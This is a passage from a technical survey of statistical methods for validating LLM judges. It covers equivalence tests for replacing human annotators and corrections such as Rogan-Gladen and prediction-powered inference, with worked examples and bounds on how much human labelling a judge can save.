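He et al. use the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), because an ordinary significance test can miss a difference when there is too little data and so cannot show that two levels of agreement are the same. The evaluators first choose a margin within which a difference would not matter. They then test separately whether they can rule out a fall in agreement larger than the margin and a rise larger than the margin. The model passes only if they can rule out both. He et al. set the margin by multiplying the difference in alpha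 between two separate groups of people by a fraction that determines how strict the test is.

They tested GPT-4o mini on 100 films from MovieLens, a collection of viewers' ratings, and 100 political statements from PolitiFact that crowdworkers had rated for truthfulness. As a control, they replaced each person's labels with random ones. Each p-value below is the larger of the two from a pair of tests.

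| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with GPT-4o mini in one place | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels in one place | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p-value, GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

GPT-4o mini passed the test on films and failed it on political statements. He and colleagues conclude that models can replace people more easily on matters of taste than on fact-checking. The PolitiFact result is weak support for this conclusion, because GPT-4o mini changed alpha by only 0.002, far less than the margin, and random labels came closer to passing than it did. He and colleagues show mathematically that replacing one person has less effect in a larger group, so even random labels barely change alpha among 43 people. The margin was also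 unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.030 across ten repetitions.

The p-values have a further problem. He et al. estimate alpha on hundreds of random resamples of the same items, and their formula seems to treat each resample as a new observation. If so, drawing more resamples can lower the p-value without any new labels. On MovieLens, the p-values did tend to fall as the number of resamples rose.

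Even a flawless equivalence test would be a poor way to decide whether to replace annotators, because a judge that is more accurate than people can fail by raising agreement. Omar and colleagues showed this with simulated judges that made fewer errors than the simulated people. About 98% of them passed a test that ruled out only a loss of agreement, but 3% passed one that also ruled out a gain. Equivalence is a better goal when researchers want a model to reproduce the variety of human answers.

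### Panels without shared annotators

The alt-test needs people who have each labelled many of the same items, and crowdsourced data often lack them. Omar and colleagues designed the AltRA-Test for such data. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label and compares alpha before and after. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha).

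The adviser's judge would fail. Suppose that, besides the 16 answers on which it disagrees with every lawyer, it sides with a lone dissenting lawyer on 2, which gives the 82% agreement with the majority. If each lawyer calls about 60% of the answers correct, alpha is about 0.56 among the lawyers and 0.46 when the judge replaces one of them. The drop of 0.10 is more than twice the allowance of 0.044. Testing more answers would not help, because the estimated drop itself exceeds the allowance. The same judge passes the alt-test at the value suggested for experts, so readers need to know which test and which allowance were used to interpret a claim that a judge passed a replacement test.

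Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first, 71 of the 201 model-dataset combinations passed (35%). With each model's best prompt, 95 passed (47%). Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model or the prompt. Every model tested on restaurant reviews passed, but none passed on persuasiveness, hate speech, image captions or the intensity of loneliness.

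On datasets where both tests were possible, the AltRA-Test and the alt-test gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases. In simulations, the AltRA-Test was better at telling good judges from bad ones, though its designers set up those simulations. They also tried it on one real dataset with known answers, a collection of photographs that people label correctly 94% of the time. Of 45 combinations of model and prompt, 9 were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of those passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This result is encouraging, but naming the object in a photograph is much simpler than judging an essay or legal advice.

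### Weak or inconsistent panels

Both tests compare a judge with the particular annotators on the panel. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher could recruit careless annotators to make a judge look good, but argue that a judge is unlikely to pass when annotators disagree a lot, because the noise makes it hard to establish whether the judge or an annotator is better.

The second point does not always hold. Omar and colleagues applied the alt-test to ratings of synthetic speech on which people barely agreed (alpha 0.05), and six of seven models passed at an ε of 0.1. In their simulations of the AltRA-Test, a judge that answered at random passed 62% to 92% of runs when human alpha was below 0.05, but none when alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. They recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Calderon and colleagues set no minimum, but ask researchers to publish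 the annotators' agreement and qualifications, and to use more items and a smaller ε when agreement is low.

High agreement among annotators is no guarantee either, because they can share a mistake. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators who tended to pick the same wrong label, and a judge that did not share this tendency but made more errors overall. The inferior judge passed the alt-test in 18% of runs and the AltRA-Test in 2%. If the judge shares the annotators' mistake, neither test can detect it. Annotators can also agree with one another but not with experts, as the crowdworkers did in the SummEval ratings that Narayanan analysed. A judge that resembled the experts would probably fail when tested against those crowdworkers.

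When good annotators are scarce, Calderon and colleagues suggest relying on a single expert. The evaluators compare the judge's labels and those of several non-experts with the expert's, and test whether the judge's labels are closer. For the tenants' adviser, the expert could be an experienced housing lawyer and the non-experts law students. This test suits evaluators choosing between a judge and cheaper human labour, but the judge will look better if the students label poorly. Another variant gives more weight to annotators who did well on a qualification test.

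### Legitimate minority views

In some tasks, an annotator who disagrees with the rest may be right, or may hold a view that deserves to count. For example, one person may recognise an insult that the others miss. The alt-test scores the judge and each annotator by how well they match the rest of the panel, so this person gets a low score and is the easiest for the judge to beat. Having more such people on a panel can therefore make it easier for a judge that ignores their views to pass.

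Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items that only one annotator flags, or to annotators from the group concerned. Both changes are easy to make, but researchers must first decide whose disagreement matters. They can also change the test's scoring so that it penalizes missed hate speech, for example, more than a false alarm.

If the annotators' backgrounds are known, evaluators can run the test separately within each group. Omar and colleagues did this with 123 people who had rated the safety of chatbot conversations, forming 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed the AltRA-Test on the whole panel, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed among Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed there and in two other groups. The models failed only narrowly, and with 13 groups some failures are likely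 by chance. These results justify collecting more labels from those groups but don't prove that the models misjudge their views.

### How far a pass extends

A pass applies only to the kinds of item and judgement tested. On the skin lesions, all the models tested by Calderon and colleagues passed the test on colour features, such as a bluish glow, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, a difference that a single overall result would have hidden. Calderon and colleagues advise testing each criterion and each domain separately and correcting all the p-values together. Five domains with three annotators each would give 15 p-values and a result such as "passes in three of five domains". They have no good solution for a judge that works across hundreds of domains, since each domain would need its own panel of annotators.

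A pass applies only to the prompt and model version tested. Successive Claude and GPT judges differed enough in strictness that a new version needs a new test.

A judge can pass the alt-test even if its average score is inaccurate, because the test does not account for the direction of the judge's errors. The adviser's judge, for example, passes at an ε of 0.2 despite its bias of 6 points. If the average score matters, evaluators need to correct it with human labels whether or not the judge has passed.

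## How can a few human labels correct a judge's scores?

The adviser's judge passed 66% of the 200 answers that people had also labelled, 6 points above the true rate of 60%. Suppose the same judge then grades 2,000 more of the adviser's answers, none of them labelled by people, and again passes 66%. Evaluators can use the 200 existing labels to see how the judge errs and estimate how many of the new answers people would call correct.

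### Why more judging does not help

The adviser's judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so it fails 10% of correct answers and passes 30% of incorrect ones. It overrates any system whose true rate is below 75% and underrates any system above that, because its mistaken passes outnumber its mistaken fails until correct answers are three times as common as incorrect ones. A system with a true rate of 20% would score 42%, which is 22 points too high.

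Grading more answers narrows the confidence interval but leaves it centered on the wrong number. With 2,000 answers, the 95% margin for a pass rate of 66% is about 2 points, so the interval runs from 64% to 68% and excludes the true rate of 60%. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with this sensitivity and specificity 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates. At all but a few of those rates, the intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate.

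Significance tests on a judge's raw scores can give false positives even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated such tests and found that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, false positives were most common when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

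### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If *t* is a system's true rate, the judge's pass rate *p* combines the correct answers that it rightly passes and the incorrect answers that it wrongly passes:

*p* = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*).

Solving this for *t* gives

*t* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. For the adviser, it gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6, or 60%.

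The denominator is Youden's *J*, the difference between the judge's pass rates on correct and incorrect answers. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes both kinds equally often. The adviser's judge has a *J* of 0.6, so when a system's true rate rises by 10 points, its pass rate rises by only 6. Dividing by 0.6 corrects for this but also magnifies sampling error.

Those errors come from three estimates. With *n* judge-only answers, and *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ incorrect answers in the calibration set, the variance is approximately

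[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + *t*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁] / *J*².

| Source of uncertainty | Items | Variance, in squared percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 2,000 | 1.1 |
| Specificity | 80 | 4.2 |
| Sensitivity | 120 | 2.7 |
| Sum | | 8.0 |
| Sum divided by *J*² = 0.36 | | 22.3 |

The standard error is the square root of 22.3, or 4.7 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 9.3 points. Having the judge grade a million more answers would reduce the margin only to 8.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small calibration set.

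Lee and colleagues also adjust for small samples, partly by adding one success and one failure to the counts used to calculate sensitivity and specificity. For the adviser, their interval runs from about 50% to 69%. In their simulations, such intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. They also tested the correction on users' votes between pairs of older chatbots, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction reduced the bias in all six models' win rates, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials.

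### Prediction-powered inference

A simpler approach is to subtract the judge's average error on the calibration set from its average score on the new answers. For the adviser, subtracting 6 points from 66% again gives 60%. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference (PPI), in 2023. It works with any numerical score and does not require estimates of the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

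The variance of the estimate has two parts, one from the judge's pass rate on the new answers and one from its average error on the calibration set. Count an error as +1 if the judge wrongly passes an answer, −1 if it wrongly fails one, and 0 if it agrees with the reference label. Of the 200 answers, 24 count as +1, 12 as −1 and 164 as 0. The average is 0.06 and the average square is 36/200 = 0.18, so the variance of the errors is 0.18 − 0.06² = 0.1764. Then

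variance = 0.66 × 0.34 / 2,000 + 0.1764 / 200 = 0.00099,

and the 95% margin is 6.2 points.

Researchers also use PPI when a model does a simpler task than judging quality. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) tested eight models on travel questions, such as which train arrives before sunset. One language model extracted the answer from each reply, and a program checked it. The researchers reviewed 5,760 extractions by hand, found that 95% to 99% were accurate, depending on the task, and used PPI to correct for the remaining errors. Correction is worthwhile even at this accuracy because the extractor made mistakes on 6.5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies but only 1.4% of Command A's, a difference large enough to distort a close comparison.

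### PPI++

The PPI formula can also be written as

estimate = human pass rate on the calibration set + (judge's pass rate on new items − judge's pass rate on the calibration set).

The estimate starts at 60%, the figure from the human labels, and moves up or down by how much higher or lower the judge rates the new answers than the labeled ones. PPI++ multiplies this adjustment by a weight, λ, chosen to minimize the estimate's variance.

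A weight helps because PPI counts each extra pass from the judge as one more correct answer, which is too much. People marked as correct 108 of the 132 answers the judge passed (82%) and 12 of the 68 it failed (18%). An extra pass therefore raises the expected number of correct answers by only 0.64, the difference between those shares. The best λ is slightly lower than 0.64, because the judge's pass rate on the new answers is an estimate. It is 0.64 × *n*/(*n* + *m*), where *n* is the number of new answers and *m* is the size of the calibration set. With 2,000 new answers and 200 in the calibration set, λ is 0.58.

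The same formula covers the other estimates. If λ is 0, only the human labels count, and if λ is 1, the result is ordinary PPI. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* proves that setting λ to 1/*J* gives exactly the Rogan-Gladen estimate. For a fixed λ, the variance is

*t*(1 − *t*)/*m* + λ² × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*) − 2λ × *t*(1 − *t*) × *J*/*m*.

The first term is the uncertainty from the human labels alone, and the second is the noise that the judge's two pass rates add. The third term reduces the total uncertainty. If the calibration set happens to contain unusually good answers, both people and the judge will tend to pass more of them, so the judge's pass rate helps to reveal and correct this sampling error.

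| Estimate | λ | Human labels | Judge's noise | Saving | Total variance | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 6.8 points |
| PPI++ | 0.58 | 12.0 | 4.2 | −8.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 points |
| PPI | 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 | −14.4 | 9.9 | 6.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.67 | 12.0 | 34.3 | −24.0 | 22.3 | 9.3 points |

All four estimates are 60%, because the judge passed 66% of both sets. The margins differ a lot, and Rogan-Gladen's is wider than the margin from using the human labels alone. If the judge had passed 69% of the new answers instead, the human labels alone would still give 60%, while PPI++ would give about 62%, PPI 63% and Rogan-Gladen 65%. A 3-point gap between the two pass rates could easily be chance, because the pass rate on 200 answers has a standard error of 3.3 points, but Rogan-Gladen still multiplies the whole gap by 1.67.

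### Precision or protection against a changing mix

Researchers disagree about which correction to recommend. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance any standard estimator can achieve. Both proofs assume that the calibration set is a random sample of the items being evaluated.

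Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used about 40 to 50 votes per pair of models for calibration. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and an almost useless 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. Both judges were weak, with *J* between 0.14 and 0.46. By the usual formula, the human votes alone would have given intervals 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added little or nothing even with PPI++.

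Other estimators can have lower variance, but Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it still works when the mix of correct and incorrect answers changes. This matters because people often label a calibration set once and keep using it for new systems and questions. The competing system, for example, has a true rate of 90% but a raw score of 84% from the adviser's judge. When evaluators correct that score with the adviser's 200 labels, the estimators give very different results.

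| Estimate for the competing system | Result | What must be the same in the calibration set and the new items |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 60% | The share of correct answers |
| PPI++ | 70.5% | The average of the human label minus λ times the judge's label |
| PPI | 78% | The judge's average error |
| Rogan-Gladen | 90% | Sensitivity and specificity |

Only Rogan-Gladen gives the right answer. PPI subtracts the adviser's 6 points of bias, although the judge underrates the stronger system by 6 points. PPI++ does even worse because, with a λ of 0.58, it counts only about 10 of the 18 points between the two systems' pass rates. With a random sample of the same system's answers, this partial weighting makes the estimate more precise, but here it leaves out part of a real difference.

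Lee and colleagues accept wider intervals in order to handle changes in the mix, which Chen and colleagues leave to future work. If evaluators can label a random sample of each system's own answers, they should use PPI++. If they have only labels from another system or an earlier period, PPI and PPI++ are unsafe, and Rogan-Gladen is worth considering if the judge's sensitivity and specificity carry over.

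### When the judge's error rates do not carry over

Using the same judge and prompt does not guarantee the same error rates. A judge may be more lenient with long answers, or with answers from its own model family, and systems differ in both respects. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 on the adviser's answers but 0.8 on the competing system's, perhaps because the competitor words good advice in an unusual way. The competitor's pass rate falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 75%, and the correction gives (0.75 − 0.3) / 0.6, also 75%. Its true rate is still 90%, so a 10-point drop in sensitivity has produced a 15-point error. In general, the error is

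[*t* × change in sensitivity − (1 − *t*) × change in specificity] / *J*,

where *J* is the value from the calibration set. The weaker the judge, the more the correction magnifies any mismatch.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows how badly this can fail on real data. It compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU multiple-choice test. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The reference labels came from the answer key. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

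| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

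In biology, the judge's sensitivity was 98.8% for Qwen and 74.6% for Gemma. Applying Qwen's error rates to both models turned Gemma's small lead into an apparent deficit of 33 points, with an interval far from zero. This was much worse than using the raw scores. With the same total number of labels, split between the two models, PPI++ correctly showed Gemma ahead but exaggerated the lead, and its interval also excluded the true value. The judge graded Gemma's biology answers so poorly (its *J* was 0.09) that PPI++ relied almost entirely on the calibration questions, where Gemma's lead was probably larger by chance.

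The mathematics result shows that comparing the judge's *J* between models is not enough to justify sharing labels. *J* was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero, so the data did not clearly show that the judge treated the models differently. Sharing Qwen's labels still created a 9-point lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied.

Raw scores can also give the right difference between two models by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points. These errors cancelled, so the raw lead of 2.5 points almost matched the true lead of 2.6.

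These are small models by current standards, and hiding the final answer made judging harder than usual. With a stronger judge and a clear rubric, error rates would probably differ less between models, and a higher *J* would magnify the differences less. Even so, evaluators should check whether error rates are equal across models. If they suspect that a visible feature such as length causes a difference, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for short and long answers, correcting each group's score and then combining the results. This leaves fewer labels for each estimate.

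### Checking a correction with fresh labels

Collecting a few new labels to test whether the old correction still works is cheaper than collecting a full calibration set for every system. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes this as a routine audit. Evaluators first use data from one system to estimate the average reference label for each judge score. For the adviser, a pass would predict 0.82 and a fail 0.18. They then label a small sample of a new system's outputs and check whether the average gap between the reference labels and these predicted values is zero. If it is not, they should either recalibrate or decline to report an absolute score for that system.

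An experiment tested this procedure on nearly 5,000 user prompts with five systems. The calibration from a base system carried over to a near-copy, a more expensive model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a system deliberately made unhelpful, whose true quality was 0.31 lower than predicted on a scale from 0 to 1, and the audit detected this failure. The reference labels came from GPT-5, not people, so the experiment shows that the procedure works but not how often a judge's calibration carries over for human labels.

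A small audit can detect only large failures. In the adviser example, 50 new labels would give a margin of about 11 points. That would catch a gap of 31 points but not a gap of 5, which could easily reverse a close comparison. A system that passes may still have a meaningful error, so evaluators should publish the interval for the average gap along with the verdict.

### How to divide the calibration labels

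Rogan-Gladen needs correct answers to estimate sensitivity and incorrect answers to estimate specificity. The two estimates usually do not contribute equally to the uncertainty, so Lee and colleagues choose how many labels to spend on each. They start with a pilot of, for example, 10 correct and 10 incorrect answers and estimate the judge's two error rates. Let κ be the rate at which the judge passes incorrect answers divided by the rate at which it fails correct ones. With *m* labels in total, the number of correct answers to include is

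*m*₁ = *m* / (1 + (1/*p* − 1) × √κ),

and the remaining labels go to incorrect answers. The calibration set gets more incorrect answers when the judge passes few answers overall or makes most of its mistakes on incorrect ones.

For the adviser, κ is 0.3/0.1 = 3, and the formula gives 106 correct and 94 incorrect answers instead of 120 and 80. This reduces the margin only from 9.3 to 9.1 points. The choice matters more for a weak system. If the true rate were 20%, an equal split would give a margin of 12.7 points, and the formula's split of 59 correct and 141 incorrect answers would give 11.0. However, a simple random sample, with about 40 correct and 160 incorrect answers, would give a slightly smaller margin of 10.6. The formula is an approximation that works best when sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1. Lee and colleagues compared it only with an equal split.

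In practice, nobody knows which answers are correct until people have labelled them, so evaluators can draw from a pool that already has labels. They could also find incorrect answers faster by searching those the judge marked incorrect, but that would distort the estimates of sensitivity and specificity unless they reweighted the items.

Ordinary PPI also doesn't work with a deliberately balanced calibration set. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the adviser's judge would wrongly fail 10 and wrongly pass 30, overstating the pass rate by 10 points instead of 6. The PPI estimate for the adviser would then be 56%, and the PPI++ estimate, which gives more weight to the artificial 50% human pass rate, would be about 53%. Evaluators therefore need to choose the correction before they collect the labels.

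### Working with very few labels

PPI++ calculates the weight λ from the calibration labels, so λ is unreliable when there are only a few. Arawjo's software reduces this problem by pulling λ towards a more stable target and allowing for the uncertainty in λ. The software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels, a cut-off that Arawjo describes as only loosely based on simulations.

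Arawjo also gives a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its labels and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The adviser's judge has a squared correlation of 0.385, just under the recommended level, yet it reduces the margin from 6.8 to 5.5 points, so the rule is best treated as a rough guide. The squared correlation also sets the upper limit on how much human labelling a judge can save.

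Another approach to scarce labels is to rule out implausible error rates. Maximum likelihood finds the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed labels most probable. It uses the four counts in the calibration table and the numbers of passes and fails among the new answers. In large samples it is as precise as PPI++. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) adds limits on sensitivity and specificity to this method. The limits are the range that contains each rate with 75% probability, based on the human labels.

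For the adviser's judge, sensitivity would have to be between about 0.86 and 0.92 and specificity between 0.64 and 0.75. The estimates of 0.9 and 0.7 are inside those limits, so the result stays at 60%. The limits matter when the judge's pass rate on the new answers differs from its pass rate on the calibration set. They restrict how much of that difference can be accounted for by revising the judge's error rates, so more of it has to be treated as a change in the true rate.

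If the evaluators knew the judge's error rates exactly, the adviser's margin would fall from 5.5 to 3.1 points. But limits that exclude the real error rates introduce a bias. Shen and colleagues prove that if evaluators fix the rates at slightly wrong values, this bias remains however much data they collect, so the method can outperform alternatives when labels are few but do worse when there are many. For a system that rarely fails, a wrong assumption about how often the judge rejects correct answers does the most damage.

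In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the limits lowered the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. That is a small gain, like shortening a 5.5-point margin to about 5.2. Grouping items by the judge's confidence and estimating its error rates separately in each group lowered the error more, by up to about 23% on the comments and 30% on the replies. Shen and colleagues use the same human labels to set the limits and to fit the model, and their proofs do not cover this reuse.

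### Grades and search rankings

The Rogan-Gladen correction also works for rubrics with several grades. For each correct grade, evaluators estimate how often the judge gives each of the other grades. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 paper reviews on a six-grade scale with a judge that favoured the middle grades. On average, the judge gave 312 papers a "weak accept" when 250 deserved one, and the correction reduced the count to 265. The corrected counts varied more from run to run than the raw ones. Six grades require 30 error rates, compared with two for a two-grade rubric, so evaluators with few labels may need to merge rare grades.

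PPI handles numerical grades without change. PPI++ is less efficient with these grades than with yes-or-no labels, because its single λ assumes that each step up the judge's scale corresponds to the same change in the human score. If the step from 4 to 5 reflects a much bigger difference in quality than the step from 2 to 3, evaluators can instead estimate the average human score for each judge grade. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this gave narrower intervals than PPI++, and that all the corrected methods remained accurate on average.

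Search engines pose a further problem, because people label single documents but the score is calculated for a whole query. Precision@K is the share of the first K results that are relevant. The relevant documents could be any subset of a catalogue of millions, which gives too many possibilities to calculate. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, points out that only the K retrieved documents affect the score, which leaves 2^K possible patterns of relevance, or 16 when K is 4. The judge gives each document a probability of being relevant, and the method averages the precision over all the patterns, weighted by their probability. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, the expected precision is their average, 0.55. PPI++ can then correct these query-level scores using queries that people have labelled.

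On a public collection of shopping searches, 30 human-labelled queries alone gave a standard error of 4.45 points for Precision@4. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgements on 60,000 other queries reduced it to 3.50. Divekar also used the method on a live search system, ranking two new versions above the existing one with 100 human labels and 8,400 model judgements. A live test with customers produced the same order, and the top-ranked version raised daily sales by about 4%. This is encouraging, but a random ordering of three versions would be right one time in six.

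The judge's uncorrected scores could not separate the three versions. It seems likely that the judge shrank the gaps between them, as the adviser's judge does when it turns a 30-point lead into an 18-point one. Divekar instead attributes the problem to an upward bias of similar size in all three, but an equal bias would have left the gaps unchanged. The correction also requires the labelled queries to come from the same population as the rest, so a shop whose customers search for different things in December would need new labels.

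## How much human labelling does a judge save?

With PPI++, 200 human labels and 2,000 further verdicts from the judge give the adviser's score a margin of 5.5 points. Without the judge, the evaluators would need 308 human labels for the same margin. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) calls the ratio of these two label counts the sample efficiency factor. Here it is 308/200, or 1.54.

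### The ceiling set by correlation

Grading more answers with the judge raises the factor, but only up to a limit. Let ρ be the Pearson correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels, counting "correct" as 1 and "incorrect" as 0. Dorner and colleagues prove that the factor cannot exceed

1 / (1 − ρ²).

For yes-or-no labels, ρ² equals *J*² × *t*(1 − *t*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), where *t* is the true rate, *p* is the judge's pass rate and *J* is the sensitivity plus the specificity minus 1. The adviser's judge has a ρ² of 0.36 × 0.24 / 0.2244, or 0.385, so its factor cannot exceed 1.63. With 2,000 judge-only answers, the factor is 1.54.

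By the formula, ρ² is the largest share of human labels that the judge can save, so the adviser's evaluators can save at most 38.5% of theirs. Savings in Arawjo's simulations are slightly below the maximum, with a factor of about 1.5 at a ρ² of 0.4, compared with the formula's limit of 1.67.

A more sophisticated method of correcting for the judge's errors would not help much. Dorner and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no labels, no unbiased estimator has lower variance than PPI++, provided people label a random sample and the estimator uses only each item's labels.

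### The factor-of-two limit

Their main theorem concerns new models that may be better than any available judge. If the judge's rate of agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's true success rate, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2, so the judge can at best halve the human labelling.

For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and a judge grades 100 of the answers incorrectly. The judge's errors could be split between the model's right and wrong answers in different ways.

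| | Judge that catches every wrong answer | Judge that misses half of them |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers failed, out of 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Right answers failed, out of 900 | 100 | 50 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| ρ² | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Highest possible factor | 1.8 | 1.25 |

The judge in the first column does as well as any judge with 100 errors can. Every answer it passes is correct, but only half of the answers it fails are wrong. A good model makes few mistakes, so a judge that errs as often can raise as many false alarms as there are real mistakes to find. If the model and the judge were both right 99% of the time, the ceiling would rise to 1.98, but it never exceeds 2.

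If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the model, with ε below 1, the limit on the factor rises to 2/ε. The adviser fails on 40% of questions and its judge errs on 18%, so ε is 0.45 and the limit is 4.4. The actual ceiling is 1.63, so the bound can be a poor guide to how much labelling a judge will save.

Dorner and colleagues prove a weaker version for judges that give a probability instead of a verdict. It covers only PPI with the best weight, not every unbiased estimator, and it replaces the agreement rate with "soft agreement", the average probability that the judge assigns to the human label after recalibration. (Recalibration adjusts the probabilities so that, for example, people accept 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8.) A calibrated judge's mean squared error is half of 1 minus its soft agreement, so if soft agreement is no higher than *t*, the error is at least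 (1 − *t*)/2. Dividing this by the variance of the human labels, *t*(1 − *t*), shows that the judge leaves at least 1/(2*t*) of that variance unexplained, which is at least half because *t* cannot exceed 1.

### Why high agreement is not enough

The adviser's judge agrees with people on 82% of answers and can save 38.5% of the labels. The judge for the second system in the earlier comparison of agreement measures agreed with people on 92% of answers but caught only 2 of 10 wrong answers. Its ρ² is 0.025, so it can save 2.5% of the labels, or 5 out of 205. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can have any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%, and no bias, and still save no labels.

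Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is more informative. It determines *J*, and ρ² always lies between 4*t*(1 − *t*)*J*² and *J*. For the adviser's judge, these bounds are 0.35 and 0.60, and the true value is close to the lower one, as it consistently was in Dorner and colleagues' experiments.

Agreement is an equally poor measure of bias. At an agreement rate of *r*, the judge bias can be as large as 1 − *r* in either direction. The adviser's judge has a bias of only 6 points because its errors partly cancel. If all 36 errors had gone the same way, the bias would have been 18 points. A judge with 82% agreement on each of two systems could therefore overrate one by 18 points and underrate the other by as much. Evaluators could be sure of the order only if the true rates differed by more than 36 points. For systems 2 points apart, they would need more than 99% agreement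 on both.

That is a worst case, and an inaccurate judge can still rank models well. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right on only 60% of MMLU questions but made its errors at random, and it ranked the models almost perfectly.

A judge's errors can be far from random when it is weaker than the models it ranks. Suppose a judge answers a set of yes-or-no questions, gets 80% right, and evaluators use its answers as the key. Two better models correctly answer every question the judge got right and some that it got wrong.

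| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 85% | 95% |
| Matches the judge because both are right | 80% | 80% |
| Matches the judge because both are wrong | 15% | 5% |
| Score from the judge | 95% | 85% |

The better model gets the lower score because it can improve on the judge only by disagreeing with it. With more than two such models, the judge reverses the whole ranking. Adding human labels doesn't make this judge much more useful either, because its factor is at most 1.125.

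Dorner and colleagues illustrated the reversal on MMLU by using GPT-4's answers as the answer key and scoring imaginary models made by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's mistakes. In a more realistic case, they used Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were right, as the key for the ten best models on a public leaderboard in July 2024. This badly scrambled the ranking but did not fully reverse it. Real models get some questions wrong that a weaker judge gets right, and a judge that sees an answer may recognise it as correct even if it would have answered differently.

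### Experiments with the models of 2024

Dorner and colleagues calculated the ceiling on this factor for judges such as GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B. On MMLU, it was below 2, often well below, except when these models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, with experts' majority votes as reference labels and GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to 2 for some of the six models judged but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model tested judged the weakest.

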